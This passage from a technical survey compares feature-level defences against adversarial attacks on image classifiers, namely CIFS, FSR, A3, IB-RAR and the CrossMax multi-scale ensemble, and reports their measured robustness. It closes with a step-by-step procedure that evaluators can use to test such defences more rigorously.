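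The gain from CIFS holds up better under attack, but little or none of it remains if training stops at the best epoch. All the results above come from the last epoch, by which time the plain network had begun to overfit. At each network's best epoch, the ResNet-18 with CIFS had 49.76% accuracy under PGD and the plain ResNet-18 had 49.47%. On a WRN-28-10, the plain network did better, with 54.17% against 52.03% for CIFS.

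### Correcting activations instead of removing them

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2023; not the Kim of the NRF attack), in *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness*, argue that activations that lead to a wrong prediction still contain useful evidence. Their module, FSR, learns a mask that divides a layer's activations into a robust part and a non-robust part. A small network then adjusts the non-robust part so that it helps the correct prediction, and the module adds the two parts back together. On CIFAR-100, FSR raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under 100 steps of PGD from 23.43% to 24.30%. Accuracy rose from 22.46% to 22.95% when an image counted only if the model classified it correctly under every attack in the test.

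The newest of these modules is A3, from Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*. A3 learns a mask m over channels and rescales them in proportion to their total activation:

f = ln(1 + s₂) / ln(1 + s₁)

Here s₁ is the sum of the absolute activations in the layer, and s₂ is the part of that sum from the masked channels. A3 multiplies the masked channels by 1 − f and the rest by f. Suppose three channels have totals of 60, 30 and 9, and the mask selects the second. Then f is ln 31 / ln 100, or about 0.75, so the second channel falls from 30 to 7.6, the first from 60 to 44.7, and the third from 9 to 6.7.

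Flipping a sign turns the same module into an amplifier, with multipliers of 1 + f and 2 − f. A3 uses this version only in training, as a negative example. One loss term penalises the network if attenuating an attacked image's activations gives a higher cross-entropy than amplifying them. Another pulls the attenuated logits of the attacked image towards those of the clean image and away from the amplified logits.

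Gonçalves and colleagues retested the older modules alongside their own. The table gives accuracies for adversarially trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Module | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.04% | 47.51% | 48.19% | 44.28% |
| CAS | 82.45% | 48.93% | 50.20% | 43.40% |
| CIFS | 80.62% | 49.45% | 49.06% | 43.65% |
| FSR | 82.78% | 50.05% | 49.24% | 45.92% |
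| A3 | 84.37% | 57.01% | 52.33% | 47.28% |

They repeated this for two architectures, three datasets and three training methods. Under AutoAttack, CAS and CIFS were worse than no module in all 18 combinations. FSR was better than no module in 14, and its effect ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 1.6. A3 was better in all 18, by 0.9 to 4.3 points.

A3's gain is therefore probably real, but much smaller than the gain measured under PGD. In the table, A3 adds 9.5 points under PGD and 3.0 under AutoAttack. In another of their tests, switching off the module in a network trained with it lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by only 0.56 points, to 46.72%, but lowered accuracy under PGD by 8.14 points, to 48.87%. Most of the gain that remains under AutoAttack thus comes from training with the module. At test time, the module mainly makes PGD less effective.

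A3 passes the usual checks for misleading gradients. PGD gets stronger with more steps and larger budgets, and Square Attack is weaker than the white-box attacks. But none of the reported attacks targets the layer A3 modifies. An easy next test would be to compute adversarial examples with A3's module off and then test them with it on.

Unlike the bottleneck mask of Kim, Lee and Ro, the A3 mask is computed without the image's label. Accuracy on clean images is 85.11% with the module off, 85.04% when only the unmasked channels are kept, and 32.40% when only the masked ones are kept. The mask therefore separates more useful channels from less useful ones, but accuracy doesn't rise to nearly 100%, as it did when the label helped to choose the channels.

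### Changing the training instead

Some defences put most of the work into training, which leaves less machinery for an attack to get stuck on. Xu, Perin and Picek (2023), in *IB-RAR*, add an information bottleneck to the loss:

L = L_CE + α Σ I(X, T_l) − β Σ I(Y, T_l)

The two sums apply the bottleneck's penalty and reward to the output T_l of each layer l. Xu and colleagues replace mutual information with HSIC, a measure of dependence that is easier to estimate from a batch of images. They also remove the 5% of channels in the last convolutional layer that depend least on the label, partly because Kim, Lee and Ro had found that non-robust channels in that layer were very harmful.

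On an adversarially trained VGG-16, IB-RAR raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 42.45% to 45.09% under ten steps of PGD and from 37.80% to 41.83% under Carlini–Wagner. With MART training, accuracy under PGD fell slightly, from 44.64% to 44.34%. The main tables don't include AutoAttack, although the paper describes an attack designed for the defence. At least one of the standard attacks seems to have failed, since on a plain adversarially trained ResNet-18, Carlini–Wagner lowered accuracy only from 75.05% to 74.09%, while FAB lowered it to 42.26%.

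IB-RAR's most surprising result is 35.86% accuracy under ten-step PGD without adversarial training. Ordinary networks usually have almost no accuracy left at the perturbation size used, so ten steps are not enough to establish that figure.

Information Bottleneck Distillation, another method from 2023, trains a student network to match a robust teacher network. Matching the teacher's class probabilities is meant to preserve information about the label, and matching selected hidden features is meant to discard other information about the image.

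Latent adversarial training comes from the 2019 paper that introduced the Latent Attack. It fine-tunes an adversarially trained network on perturbed hidden activations, so that the later layers learn to tolerate them. Yu and colleagues included a network trained against hidden-layer attacks in the two-model test of LAFEAT described earlier:

| | Standard adversarial training | Training that also covers hidden layers |
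|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 79.56% | 83.53% |
| Accuracy under PGD, 100 steps | 47.06% | 47.17% |

The second network is four percentage points more accurate than the first on clean images and equally robust under PGD. But using the hidden layer helped LAFEAT at least as much on the second network. It caused a further 24 errors on the 10,000 test images, compared with 16 on the first network, a difference too small to mean much. There is no sign that the training prevented attacks through the hidden layer.

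### The multi-scale ensemble

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) trained a linear classifier on each layer of a ResNet-152 and attacked the network's final output. The classifiers on the last few layers switched to the wrong class, but those on earlier layers still predicted the original one. When they attacked an early or middle layer instead, the attack mostly affected nearby layers.

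This seemed to offer a defence, since an attacker would have to fool many layers at once. Their network takes in four copies of the image at different resolutions, with random noise, shifts and colour changes, and combines the predictions of its intermediate layers. A plain average would let one badly fooled layer outvote the rest, so they designed a rule called CrossMax:

1. Subtract each layer's highest logit from all its logits, so that no layer can dominate.
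2. Subtract each class's highest remaining score across the layers, so that no class can dominate.
3. For each class, output the median score, or the third highest when combining layers of one network.

In an invented example, an attack has fooled the third of three layers, and their "cat" and "dog" logits are (4, 1), (3, 2) and (0, 9). The average is higher for dog (4.0) than for cat (2.3). The first step changes the scores to (0, −3), (0, −1) and (−9, 0), and the second step changes nothing. The medians are 0 for cat and −1 for dog, so the prediction is cat.

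The example also shows a problem with testing the defence. Dog's score of −1 comes entirely from the second layer, so the gradient passes through that layer alone. As the attack proceeds, a different layer may determine the score, and the gradient then changes abruptly. The random changes to the image make the gradient noisier still.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that combinations of three networks, without adversarial training, reached about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under the version of AutoAttack for randomised models. The tests used 128 and 512 images. They also found that attacks on the defence changed images in ways people could recognise, such as turning a pear into two apples, and took this as a sign of robustness.

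In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained single networks with the released code because the larger models were not public. They tested 100 images with a perturbation bound of 8/255 and averaged the results over ten runs. Each PGD row in the table adds to the attack in the row above it.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
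|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + average in place of CrossMax when computing the attack | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + averaged gradients over the random changes | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more steps, more averaging and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Worst case, including a similar APGD attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The step that replaces CrossMax attacks the intermediate layers by raising the loss of their averaged predictions. The evaluators then test the resulting images on the original defence. This step lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 21 points, over a hundred times the drop that attacking hidden layers usually adds on strong adversarially trained networks. The effect was so large because CrossMax had made the final output a poorer guide for the attack than the layers' own predictions.

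Ordinary attacks had left the early layers' features intact because the attack objective did not require changing them. That is little evidence of how hard those layers are to fool. When the attack targeted all of them together, a perturbation within the same budget was usually enough to fool them.

There were two signs that the original evaluation was too weak before anyone built the stronger attack. Plain PGD with more steps beat AutoAttack. And when Zhang and colleagues retrained the final layer so that every image had an adversarial example nearby, the original attack found one only 60% of the time.

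In the first version of the report, each stage of the attack mistakenly measured its budget from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so the changes could grow to ten times the limit. Fort found the error. The corrected attack saves its images to disk, and a separate script tests them on the original defence. The figures in the table come from the corrected version.

### A procedure for evaluators

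These cases suggest the following order of work for a defence that filters or combines hidden features:

1. Attack the complete model as it runs at test time, with the module included in the gradient computation. Find every random draw, class choice, hard mask and sorting step, since the gradient may be noisy or missing there.
2. Record the output-only baseline described earlier. PGD alone would have given CAS 88%.
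3. Build a smoother copy of the model for computing attacks. Replace a vote with an average, a hard mask with a soft one, or switch the module off. Always score the images on the original model.
4. Add an objective on the protected layer. If the defence has its own classifier there, raise that classifier's loss. Otherwise, train a linear one, as LAFEAT does.
5. Attack each protected layer separately, then together, then mixed with the output at several weights. With CAS, one module led to the weakness and the other led nowhere.
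6. Run everything on the same network without the module, trained in the same way and stopped by the same rule. The defence's gain is the difference between the two worst cases.
7. Save the altered images, and use a separate program to check their distance from the originals and count the failures.

The output-only figure was too high by at least the gap between it and the combined worst case. A gap of a few tenths of a point is normal even for good baselines. A gap of several points means the output-only attack probably failed, and the new figure may be too high as well. The evaluator should then return to the third step and keep changing the attack until accuracy stops falling. A small gap is weaker evidence that the output-only attack worked, because both attacks may be stuck at the same place in the module.
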